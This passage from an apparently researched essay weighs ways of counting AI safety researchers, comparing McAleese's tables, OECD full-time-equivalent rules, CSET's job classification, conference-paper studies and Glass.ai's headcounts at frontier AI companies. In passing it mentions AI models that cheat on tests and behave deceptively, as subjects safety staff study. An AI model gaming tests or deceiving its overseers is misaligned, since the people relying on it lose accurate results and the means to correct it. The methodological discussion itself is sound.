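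Even the 161 doesn't follow the OECD's definition, because McAleese labelled organizations rather than the people in them. He put the 40 FTEs at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) under governance, though it is mainly a research institute, and the 15 FTEs at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, under research. He may have been counting only the staff who worked on Open Philanthropy's own published research on AI. Moving GovAI into research and Open Philanthropy out of it would raise the count from 161 to 186. The largest entry in the table, the European AI Office, is a regulator, and enforcing regulations is not R&D.

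McAleese also counted Google Scholar profiles with the tag "AI governance", and found about 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. People choose these tags themselves, so the count doesn't depend on what their employer does. But a tag may describe a side interest, and the total is a head count, which can't be compared with his FTEs.

The technical table has a related problem, although most of its labels are research topics, such as interpretability. It includes 20 FTEs at MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, 18 at Constellation, a research centre and shared workspace in Berkeley, and 10 at LISA, a similar workspace in London, and its related programmes. These 48 FTEs are about 8% of the 620 in the first version. McAleese doesn't separate the people who run the programmes from the people who do research in them. Someone at a workspace may also belong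 to an organization with its own row, and would then count twice. Apart Research, which organizes research hackathons, appears twice in the first version, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another, apparently by mistake.

### Organizations that do several kinds of work

At the Leverhulme Centre, the difficulty was deciding which work was about AI safety. A staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant. Most of the centre's 25 FTEs are presumably researchers by the OECD's definition, and 25 might be about right if AI safety is defined as broadly as Harding and Kirk-Giannini define it.

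The staff member also said that some of the relevant quarter was in a group called AI:FAR and a large part was in the Kinds of Intelligence programme. That programme mainly evaluates and benchmarks AI systems and uses the results to advise policymakers. Its evaluators would fit better in McAleese's technical table than in the non-technical one.

McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each non-technical organization's staff focused on AI safety. He thought some of his guesses might be too high, and offered to lower the centre's figure. Reducing it from 25 to about 6 would take only 4% off the total of 489, but 12% off the 161 FTEs labelled "research". The staff member expected similar overcounting at other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society and has 15 FTEs in the table.

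The Future of Life Institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Its AI work is about safety under almost any definition, but much of it isn't research. In his 2022 count of researchers, McAleese first gave the institute 5. A reader objected that its website had no research section and that its team page listed only about two people as researchers. McAleese found five people working on AI policy and governance, and eventually settled on 4. In 2025 he listed the institute with 10 full-time equivalents and labelled it "advocacy".

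Anyone counting researchers at a mixed organization needs to estimate both the share of staff time spent on AI safety and the share of that time spent on research. If an institute has 40 full-time staff, spends half their time on AI safety and devotes 60% of that half to research, it has the equivalent of 12 full-time safety researchers. Someone who knows the institute can dispute one estimate without rejecting the other, which is hard to do with a single guess of 12.

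### Classifying by duties

CSET faced the same problem on a larger scale when it set out to measure the American workforce that builds AI. In April 2026 it described its approach, which separates two questions that earlier studies often combined. The first is what "AI job" means, and the second is which observable feature, such as an occupation or a listed skill, should identify those jobs. Counters who skip the first question end up defining the job by whatever is easy to observe, as when they count everyone at an AI safety organization as a safety researcher.

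CSET's earlier method relied on occupations, so it counted everyone in an occupation even if only some of them developed AI. Other researchers look for AI skills in job advertisements, where a single listed skill may be enough for a job to count. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* reports that employers now seek more than 100,000 professionals a year with expertise in AI ethics and governance, with the highest concentrations in the financial and information sectors. That is about 200 times the total in McAleese's non-technical table, but it measures demand rather than people in post, and presumably few of the jobs are research jobs.

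For its new estimate, CSET had experts read the duties in 1,023 job advertisements and judge whether each role directly contributes to the technical development of AI systems and whether it requires technical knowledge or skills specific to AI. If the answer on contribution was yes, the job counted, even if it didn't require AI skills. If the answer was "maybe", the job counted only when it clearly required AI skills. If the answer was no, the job didn't count. These rules include a project manager on a team developing AI but exclude a cloud database administrator. They are looser than CSET's written definition, which requires both AI skills and a direct contribution.

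CSET then trained a classifier to imitate these decisions and ran it on 484.6 million American job advertisements from 2010 to early 2026. A job title can be a poor guide to whether the work is AI development. Only 52% of advertisements for data scientists were for AI development, compared with 94% for machine-learning engineers. CSET applied each occupation's percentage to the number of people working in it and estimated that 519,000 people in the United States develop AI. Its earlier method, which counted whole occupations, would have given nearly 28 million, about 54 times as many.

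The 519,000 figure is less certain than it looks. CSET tested its classifier on 108 advertisements that its staff had labelled by hand. The percentages it reports imply that the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly picked 7 of the other 63. (CSET's results table swaps the 45 and the 63.) But AI development jobs were 42% of this test set and only about 0.3% of the advertisements in the full data. When such jobs are that rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many wrong picks, so the share of picks that are correct may be lower than the 86% in the test. CSET also assumes that AI development makes up the same share of an occupation's existing jobs as of its advertised ones, which nobody has tested directly for AI.

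Someone counting AI safety researchers can classify jobs by reading their duties, without using the classifier, because most safety organizations are small enough for one person to read their job advertisements and staff biographies. CSET's question about direct contribution would have to change, because it counts a project manager who contributes to a technical team, while the OECD would count him as a researcher only if he planned the scientific work. A biography or a list of recent projects, where one exists, is better evidence than an advertisement, which describes the work an employer hopes somebody will do.

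### One total or two

There is a good case for counting governance researchers together with technical ones, since both produce knowledge needed to make AI safe and the OECD treats social science as research on equal terms. The boundary between the two groups is also hard to draw. Besides the evaluators at the Leverhulme Centre, McAleese lists Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, with 5 FTEs in the technical table for "AI forecasting" and 20 in the non-technical one for "forecasting". A single total would be the same wherever those 25 were placed, provided that nobody counts the same work twice.

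One argument for counting technical and non-technical staff separately is that people need the figures for different purposes. A university that wants to train governance researchers learns little from a total dominated by machine-learning engineers, and a laboratory short of interpretability researchers can't hire lawyers to do that work. The technical figure is also closer to a count of researchers. Most rows in McAleese's technical table describe groups that do research, while he labelled only a third of the non-technical FTEs "research". Adding the tables therefore mixes a group made up mostly of researchers with people in many kinds of work.

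Adding the 620 technical FTEs in his first version to the 161 governance FTEs labelled "research" gives 781, of which governance makes up 21%. Including all 489 governance FTEs raises the total by about two-fifths, to 1,109, and roughly doubles governance's apparent share, to 44%. Descriptions of the field's composition should therefore give the technical and governance figures separately. A combined total is still useful for arguing that the field is small, as long as the writer doesn't call all 1,109 researchers.

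### A rule for role

Once a person's work has passed the test for topic, a counter can decide on the role in this order:

1. Look at what the person did over the past year. If only the employer is known, record the role as unknown.
2. Count the person as a researcher if they tried to produce new knowledge that others could use, and helped decide the question, the method or what the results meant.
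3. Put people who carried out research under someone else's direction in a separate group for technical and research support.
4. Put advice, campaigning, grantmaking, enforcement and the running of programmes under "other AI safety work".
5. If someone did several of these things, record each one, and leave the division of their time to the rule for part-time work.

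## Counting academics, students and part-time researchers

A university professor may supervise one doctoral student on interpretability, teach two courses and spend the rest of her week on computer vision. Like her, many of the academics left out of lists of organizations do safety research part-time. Anyone estimating their number first needs a rule for counting part-time work.

### From working time to FTEs

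The OECD divides the hours someone actually spends on R&D in a period, usually a calendar year, by the hours of a full-time job in that period. A full-time employee who spends 30% of her time on research counts as 0.3 full-time equivalents (FTE). One who does only research but works for just six months of the year counts as 0.5. The fractions are multiplied, so a person with a 40% contract who spends 60% of it on research and works for half the year counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.12. To count AI safety researchers, we also have to multiply by the share of each person's research that is about safety. A full-time professor who spends 60% of her time on research and half of that on safety counts as 0.3.

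The OECD also caps each person at one FTE a year, which matters when a professor consults for a company and both employers report her hours. It advises statisticians to check whether anyone below 0.1 FTE, or about 20 working days a year, contributes enough to include. Anyone they drop from the FTE total also drops out of the head count. Otherwise a professor who spent a few days on one safety paper would count as one person in the head count while adding almost nothing to the FTE total.

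The OECD counts doctoral students as researchers because they have to produce original research, but it leaves out those who pursue only independent research, even if they have funding. Students whom the university pays to do research, by salary or grant, count as its own research staff. Those who work on the university's research with outside money or none count as external personnel. Master's students count only if someone pays them for research or if statisticians can reliably separate a substantial amount of research from their coursework.

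A count of AI safety researchers should include doctoral students who do independent research. It makes sense for the OECD to leave them out, because it wants a university's research staff to match its spending on R&D. But a student writing a thesis on deceptive models is doing safety research even if the thesis has nothing to do with her university's funded projects.

Headcounts and full-time equivalents (FTEs) differ a lot at universities. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), an American federal agency, asks universities for both. Its *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel at higher education institutions* lists 394,534 researchers in the 2024 financial year but only 209,336 FTEs, about 0.53 per researcher. The ratio is higher at federally funded research centres, where research is the main activity. For these centres, NCSES's *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel*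 lists 45,978 researchers and 37,690 FTEs in 2025, or 0.82 per researcher.

The number of FTEs per researcher varies too much between universities for the national ratio of 0.53 to work for every academic head count. Auburn University in Alabama reported 1,303 researchers and 350.6 FTEs to NCSES, or 0.27 FTE per researcher, so using the national ratio would nearly double its FTE count. Its smaller campus in Montgomery reported 13 researchers totaling 0.2 FTE, and all or nearly all of them would fall below the OECD's floor. These ratios cover research of every kind, so the share of time spent on safety can only be smaller.

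Full-time equivalents (FTEs) are harder to count than people, because someone has to know how people spend their time. In NCSES's 2024 survey, 22.9% of universities didn't answer the question about FTEs, compared with 10.2% for the question about headcount. When employers can't supply the figures, the OECD suggests surveys asking staff how they divide their working hours. Someone counting safety researchers could do the same on a small scale by writing to the people on their list.

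### An invented laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory has eight members who do some AI safety research. The mix of people is invented but meant to be plausible.

| Members | Share of a full-time year spent on safety research | Heads | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Four doctoral students | 50% each | 4 | 2.0 |
| Two master's students | 20% each | 2 | 0.4 |
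| Total | | 8 | 3.7 |

The laboratory could correctly report any of four counts of its safety researchers. It has 8 by head count and 3.7 by FTE. Five people, the postdoc and the doctoral students, spend at least half their time on safety, and only the postdoc works on it full time.

The 3.7 measures capacity, so it is the right figure for estimating how much safety research the laboratory can do in a year or for comparing the laboratory with McAleese's 1,100. The headcount of 8 is better for describing who the researchers are. The OECD recommends headcounts for this purpose because a person's nationality and age can't be divided by working time. The 5 comes closest to the number of people whose main job is safety, but it leaves out the professor, so a funder looking for supervisors would miss the only senior person in the laboratory.

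The count of 1 is suitable mainly for claims about full-time researchers. McAleese described his 2022 count as both full-time researchers and FTEs, which would give 1 and 3.7 respectively for this laboratory. A hundred laboratories like it would have 800 people, 370 FTEs and 100 full-time researchers. Comparing the 800 people with McAleese's 604 technical FTEs would make these laboratories look larger than the safety organizations, though they would supply about three-fifths as much labour.

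The count also depends on which students qualify. If the master's students are unpaid and nobody can separate their research from their courses, the laboratory's count falls to 6 heads and 3.3 FTEs under the OECD's rules. If two of the doctoral students also work only on independent projects, it falls to 4 heads and 2.3 FTEs.

### How much safety research happens outside safety organizations

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gives an idea of how much work the academics missing from organization lists may be doing. A team with a grant from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, collected the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019: ICLR and ICML (both up to 2026) and NeurIPS (up to 2025).

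A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as either AI safety, defined as work on frontier models and misalignment, or a neighbouring class such as truthfulness, reliability and explainability, or ethics and fairness. It classified 2,328 papers, 4.2% of the total, as AI safety. Each of these was then assigned to one of 17 subdomains and scored on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to it.

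| Conference year | Papers about safety, out of all accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 of 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 of 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 of 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold and their share 25-fold. Some of this growth probably comes from the definition, because there were few frontier models to study in 2019. Interpretability is the largest subdomain with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. As in Silva's data, some subjects that safety organizations care about hardly appear. For example, only 9 papers cover the control of AI systems.

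The team then searched the papers' opening pages and acknowledgements for names on its own list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text had a confirmed connection to a name on the list. Among 2026 papers, 150 of 954 (16%) had one.

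The team describes the share as "slightly shrinking", but its totals suggest a steeper fall. About 450 of the 1,350 papers from before 2026 are connected, which is a third. But a list of organizations goes out of date, and leaving out new ones would lower the recent figure most.

The team defines a connection broadly. Its list includes Google DeepMind, whose staff appear on 107 of the papers, along with OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. A university group's paper also counts if it thanks Open Philanthropy for a grant, as 120 papers did. The team found no such link for the other 804 papers from 2026. It estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the connected share only to about 17%.

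The 804 papers include those from any company missing from the list, so not all of them are academic, but universities probably account for many. Under ETO's broader definition, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles, and Tsinghua ranked fifth.

The 804 papers would represent about 200 FTEs if each took a quarter of a person's working year, and about 800 if each took a full year. The team didn't measure how much labour went into a paper. McAleese's technical total falls between these estimates, at about three times the lower one. Both estimates leave out work that the conferences rejected or never received, and include papers that McAleese might not consider relevant to existential risk.

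The share of papers from outside safety organizations also overstates the share of people outside them. The team did not cover preprints or forum posts, where it acknowledges that much safety research appears. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) notes that people in the field spread their ideas across different media to exchange them faster. Staff at safety organizations may have less reason than doctoral students to submit to conferences, so a conference count probably misses more of their work.

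The labels are another weakness, because a language model assigned them from abstracts alone and may have misclassified borderline papers. The team published its rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper, so others can check the labels, but its post gives no figures for precision or recall. The team also didn't score papers for relevance to existential risk, because it found that language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed about it. Errors in the count would have to be very large to reverse the main finding that most safety papers at these conferences come from outside the organizations the team tracks.

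### Why authors do not add up to FTEs

Counting authors in a database of safety papers gives a far larger number than counting full-time equivalents (FTEs), because many authors write one safety paper and then work on something else. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's set of safety and ethics papers, 16,126 had only one paper in the set. The same happens in AI research more generally. *Studying the characteristics of scientific communities using individual-level bibliometrics* (2021) followed a sample of AI authors from 2008 to 2017 and found that 81% to 88% of each year's authors were new to the field. It classed only 7% of 2015's authors as staying.

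Author lists have also grown. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the average AI paper had about two authors in 2000 and about four in the years before 2019. A paper with twice as many authors doesn't necessarily represent twice as much work. A twelve-author paper may represent a year's work by one doctoral student and a few days from each of the other eleven authors, but an author count includes each of them as one researcher.

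Counting authors by name can make the total too low or too high. If a database merges two people called Wei Zhang, the count is one person short, and the merged author appears unusually productive. If it splits one person who publishes as both "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith", the count includes an extra person, and each entry has fewer papers than the real author. Both errors matter more when researchers need a minimum number of papers to be counted, because merging makes the minimum easier to reach and splitting makes it harder.

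### Author thresholds

The simplest way to remove occasional authors is to require at least two safety papers. Roytburg and Miller did this for their co-author network, which was otherwise too sparse to analyse, and the requirement excluded many authors.

| Authors in Roytburg and Miller's data | One or more papers | Two or more papers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 9,634 | 1,233 | 13% |
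| Safety and ethics mixed | 3,792 | 2,328 | 61% |
| Both groups together | 13,426 | 3,561 | 27% |

The largest figure in the table is about eleven times the smallest. The threshold also changes the mix of authors, removing seven in eight safety-only authors but only two in five mixed authors. This is partly because prolific authors are more likely to match both keyword lists.

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that the threshold makes their results less representative of newcomers. This is a serious limitation in a field growing so fast. In the three-conference study, three-quarters of the safety papers since 2019 appeared in 2025 and 2026, so many authors have had little time to write a second paper.

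Requiring a minimum number of papers also favours supervisors. Suppose that in one year the postdoc and the four doctoral students in the invented laboratory each publish one paper with the professor, giving the professor five. A two-paper threshold for that year would count only the professor, who supplies 0.3 of the laboratory's 3.7 FTEs, and would exclude its one full-time researcher.

Looking at the order of authors helps, because the first author of a machine-learning paper has usually done most of the work. It also puts a ceiling on the count. The 999 safety papers of 2026 can't have more than 999 first authors, apart from papers on which several people share first place. A counter could combine these ideas and report three groups for the past three years:

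1. Contributors have written at least one safety paper, in any position on the author list.
2. Active authors have written at least two safety papers, or one as first author.
3. Mainly safety authors are active, and at least half of all their papers are about safety.

In the example, the second rule counts the professor, the postdoc and all four doctoral students, but misses the master's students, who have published nothing. It also disadvantages fields such as governance, where a researcher may spend two years on one long report. Applying the third rule requires each author's complete list of papers, not just a database of safety papers.

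To convert these headcounts to FTEs, the counter can draw a random sample from each group, ask people what share of the past year they spent on safety research, and multiply the average by the size of the group. The occasional authors need the most care because there are so many of them. If a group of 8,000 spent an average of 5% of their time on safety research, they would add 400 FTEs to an unrestricted total, but the OECD's floor would exclude most or all of them. At an average of 10%, they would add 800 FTEs, more than McAleese's entire technical total.

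### Fellows, independent researchers and people between grants

Training programmes bring new researchers into safety work for a few months at a time, and they can change a count considerably. In the three-conference study, MATS leads the list of organizations with 48 papers, partly because the team credited a paper to a fellowship even when the programme appeared only in the acknowledgements. Many fellows also have a university or another employer, so adding up the researchers at each organization may count them twice. The OECD warns that a head count made this way adds up jobs rather than people.

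The date of the count matters most for this group. A programme that takes 40 full-time fellows for twelve weeks, twice a year, would have 40 fellows on a day when it is running and none between rounds. Over the whole year it would have 80 fellows, if nobody attends twice, and an average of about 18 on any day. Their labour would also come to about 18 FTEs, since each fellow works twelve weeks out of 52.

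The OECD accepts head counts taken on one date, averaged over the year or totalled for the year. It prefers a single date, the same for everyone, because yearly totals are prone to double counting, and it advises considering seasonal changes when choosing the date. For AI safety, a July count would include summer fellows whom a January count would miss. A yearly total with duplicates removed might be better for estimating how many people could take a first job, because fellows are still candidates after their programme ends.

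A fellow's place of work can also be ambiguous. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists the Anthropic Fellows Program as an affiliation for its first author. Such a person should be included in a count of safety researchers but not in a count of Anthropic's permanent staff. Glass.ai included temporary fellows in its figures for companies. Recording fellows as a separate group lets readers include or exclude them.

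Independent researchers are harder to find because no employer reports them. The OECD collects its data from institutions, so it misses people who work alone from home. But it does count the hours that unpaid volunteers work. By the same reasoning, an independent researcher with no grant counts for the hours she works, if her role meets the same test as everyone else's.

McAleese found such people by looking through the authors on the Alignment Forum. Grant lists and paper acknowledgements are also sources. The three-conference team found 10 papers that acknowledged the Long-Term Future Fund, which often supports individuals. Each source is biased, since grant lists leave out people who live on savings and forum posts leave out those who prefer to work quietly.

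Counting people between grants requires data on the whole year. Suppose a researcher works full time on a grant for seven months, continues at half time without pay for three, and then spends two months looking for work. She counts as 7/12 + (3/12 × 0.5), or about 0.71 FTE. A head count on a single date would include her if the date fell in the first ten months, but not in the last two. Asking people what they did over the previous twelve months, and recording separately whether they are working on the chosen date, avoids treating a short gap as a departure.

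### When AI systems do some of the research

Full-time equivalents (FTEs) measure human labour, and people often use them to estimate how much research a field can do. They are becoming a less reliable guide as AI models take on research tasks. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described how its AI model Claude had searched the literature, proposed training methods, trained other models and tested the results. On deception benchmarks, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers.

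The people had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%, and that proposal did far better than the average one. Claude also worked only on failures that benchmarks can already measure, which are just part of safety research. Even so, a lab with 3.7 FTEs and a large budget for such agents may now run more experiments than one with the same FTEs and no such budget, and counting heads or FTEs would not show the difference.

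## Staff of frontier AI companies who do not publish

Employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, may never appear in a publication database. Academics usually do, even when they are missing from lists of safety organizations, because a university career depends on papers. A company employee can spend years testing unreleased models for dangerous behaviour and report only to the colleagues who decide whether to release them. Her employer is on the usual lists of organizations, but the compilers have to guess how many of its staff do this work.

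The guesses vary widely. In September 2025, McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical FTEs. Six months later, Glass.ai, the London firm that searched public profiles for Olson, found 119 safety staff there. Anthropic replied that the real number was much higher.

### Titles, teams and unpublished work

Someone whose LinkedIn title is "member of technical staff" could be teaching models to write code or testing them for deception. CSET's method of reading a job's duties would distinguish the two only if the employee has described her duties somewhere.

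Much of the work also stays inside the company. Staff may monitor the company's own AI agents, or find out why a training run produced a model that cheats on tests. Unpublished work can still be research under the OECD's rules, so the people who do it belong in the target population even though no database of papers lists them.

Team names are of limited help in counting these staff because companies keep reorganizing. Olson recalls in her Mint column that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in 2023, promised it 20% of the company's computing power and dissolved it within a year. According to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post that retells press reports, OpenAI also dissolved a seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and gave its members other jobs in the company. A count based on team names would drop by seven, although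 some of those people may have continued the same work.

A different problem affects counts based on news coverage, which reports departures but rarely new hires. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* advised OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety capacity. In 2026 the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team resigned with a farewell note, and a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team resigned and criticized the company in *The Atlantic*. These reports are good evidence that particular people left, but they don't show how many people the companies hired in the meantime. OpenAI told Olson that its safety teams were large and growing.

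### Confidentiality and permission to publish

Some employees say their contracts stop them from describing their work. In 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Free Press Journal's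 *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher, and that its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones.

OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company cites its publications on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning and says that many of its researchers work with outside safety organizations. The dispute is about technical secrets, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI forbids staff to publish safety research or to say what they work on. Still, an employee who has read about it has a reason to keep her online profile short and ignore a stranger's questionnaire. This could affect the counts, because McAleese filled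 some of his rows in 2022 by asking people who worked at the organizations.

The coverage also shows that outsiders can learn little about a person's role, even when that person is in the news. The Associated Press describes all three people as safety researchers. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) places all three on the safety team but reports only that at least two were involved in safety research.

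The evidence of limits on publishing is weaker. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, mentions safety researchers at DeepMind, known to the writer, who seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay from unnamed people, and it doesn't show how many papers the company holds back. It is reason to doubt that DeepMind's published papers represent all of its safety work, but not enough to correct a count for the difference.

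### What Glass.ai counted

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, argued that AI companies invest very little in safety compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful. Her evidence was Glass.ai's estimate that 373 of the more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, worked on safety.

The firm defined safety work broadly. According to the column in Mint, the definition covered aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from driving users into psychosis. The firm also counted temporary fellows and bug-bounty participants, which Olson presents as giving the companies the benefit of the doubt.

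She describes all 373 as working full time on safety, but this can hardly be true of the bug-bounty participants, who are typically outsiders reporting flaws in their spare time. They don't belong among the 11,000 employees either, so the numerator of the 3.4% may include people who are missing from the denominator. Readers can't subtract them or the fellows because the column gives no separate figures for either group.

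Other errors make the estimate too low. Olson acknowledges that a search of public data probably misses some relevant staff. This probably lowers the 3.4% as well as the totals, because Glass.ai might have counted an employee with a generic title and a two-line profile in the company's workforce without recognizing that she works on safety. If Glass.ai had missed safety staff and everyone else equally often, both totals would be low but the percentage would be right.

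### The companies' replies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low but declined to provide better ones. xAI didn't answer. DeepMind referred to an extensive team working on safety across the company. Anthropic said that safety was embedded in all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", and that the estimate of 119 materially understated the number of its people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI".

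Anthropic's claim that safety is embedded could be true even if nobody outside the 119 worked on it full time. If 400 other employees each spent a quarter of their time on safety, they would add the equivalent of 100 full-time staff, though none of them would work on safety full time. Its separate claim about day jobs concerns the kind of people Glass.ai was trying to count, and Anthropic could have supported it with a single number.

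Anthropic's refusal to say how many safety staff it has is only weak evidence that the number is small. A company may not want rivals to know how large its teams are, or may expect an argument about whom it counted. The refusal is still some evidence, because Anthropic presents itself as the safety-focused company and would presumably gain from publishing an impressive number.

Comparing safety staff as a share of all employees gives a rough test of the embedded-safety argument. If Anthropic spreads safety work across its teams more than its rivals do, a search for recognizable safety staff should miss more people there. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites the company's registration statement for its headcount, which was about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. In March 2026 Anthropic would have had about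 4,000 employees if it added the same number each month between those dates, or about 3,100 if it grew by the same percentage each month. The 119 safety staff found there would then be 3% to 4% of its workforce. The other three companies had 254 safety staff among the remaining 7,000 to 7,900 employees, which is also 3% to 4%.

Anthropic therefore looks no more focused on safety than its rivals. Public profiles can't show whether Glass.ai missed more safety staff at Anthropic than elsewhere, as the embedded-safety argument predicts, or Anthropic has fewer of them than its reputation suggests.

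Olson's main conclusion would hold even if Glass.ai had missed many safety staff. If the true number were double Glass.ai's, they would still be under 7% of the workforce, and if it were triple, about 10%. Her image of everyone fitting on one transatlantic flight would be wrong if the number doubled, because 746 people would need more than one plane.

The share of staff working on a problem doesn't measure how much a company achieves on it. Olson notes that a core team of roughly a dozen people, out of about 4,000 staff, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding. She uses the example to show how much publicity a small humanitarian project can bring a company. The project also earned a Nobel Prize, so it is also an example of how much a dozen people can do with a large company's resources.

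### Why McAleese's figures are lower

McAleese's 2025 tables have separate technical and non-technical rows for some of the same companies.

| Company | McAleese 2025, technical FTEs | McAleese 2025, non-technical FTEs | Glass.ai 2026, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | No row | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | Not given separately |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | Not given separately |
| xAI | No row | No row | Not given separately |
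| All four | 85 | 20 | 373 |

Glass.ai's total is about 4.4 times McAleese's technical total and 3.6 times his two totals combined. The missing xAI rows may account for little of the difference. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one former employee claimed there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", though people who have just left a company in anger may exaggerate.

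Part of the gap comes from the six months between the two estimates. On the same assumptions about steady growth, Anthropic's workforce grew by 47% to 65% in that time. If its safety staff grew at the same rate, McAleese's estimate of 40 would have risen to about 59 to 66 by March 2026. Growth would then explain a quarter to a third of the difference between 40 and 119.

The definitions probably explain more. McAleese told a reader that he included company teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and that he partly estimated their size from research agendas and published work. His definition excludes most people who protect users' wellbeing or the company's networks, whom Glass.ai included. Estimating from published work also works poorly for staff who don't publish. Some of the extra people in Glass.ai's estimate must be researchers McAleese missed, but nobody can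 say how many, because the estimate combines them with people doing other kinds of safety work.

The counts also use different units. A fellow on a four-month contract is one person in Glass.ai's head count but a third of an FTE over the year.

McAleese's figures are rough. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people when McAleese listed 30, and he agreed that he might have underestimated fast-growing companies. He also acknowledged that many staff who sometimes work on safety could add significantly to a company's full-time-equivalent count. Anthropic later told Olson something similar.

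### Publications and job advertisements as substitutes

Companies don't release staff numbers, but their publications may give an indirect indication of their effort on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model estimated from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Curves fitted to each company's safety share over time rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for DeepMind and fell steadily for Anthropic.

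The writer suggests that the fall at Anthropic may have happened because its product and capability teams began to publish more, not because the company does less safety research. In an invented example, a company's safety staff write 15 posts a year and everyone else writes 5, so safety makes up 75% of the posts. The next year the safety staff write another 15 while everyone else writes 25, and the share drops to 37.5% although nobody has changed jobs.

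The counts are also small. OpenAI published 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year, so a single post can move a year's safety share by about 17 percentage points. The three companies also have different standards for publishing. A paper in DeepMind's index may be a minor result, while OpenAI seems to reserve its blog for larger ones, and the writer warns against treating a DeepMind paper and an OpenAI post as equal.

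Conference papers are an equally poor guide to staff numbers. In the three-conference study funded by BlueDot, OpenAI staff appear on more safety papers than Anthropic staff do, though McAleese lists nearly three times as many technical FTEs at Anthropic as at OpenAI. A company's papers can still show which subjects it works on, and counting the people named on them gives a minimum number of staff.

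Job advertisements describe duties that a profile may leave out. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the open roles at the leading companies in early March 2026, within weeks of Olson's column. Research roles of all kinds made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. The paper gave no figure for safety roles, but someone could count them by reading the research advertisements. OpenAI's 21 chip development roles were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in all and about 50 research advertisements to read.

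Those 50 advertisements still wouldn't show the size of the existing staff. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles may be large or not exist yet, and that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Their figures are more useful for interpreting Olson's percentage. If a company with 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, hires 1,000 salespeople, its safety share falls from 10% to 5%, even though the same 100 people are doing the same work. Comparing safety staff with other research and engineering staff would avoid this problem.

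### Four groups at the boundary

Before publishing a figure, a company would have to decide whom to include, and most of the disagreement would be about four groups.

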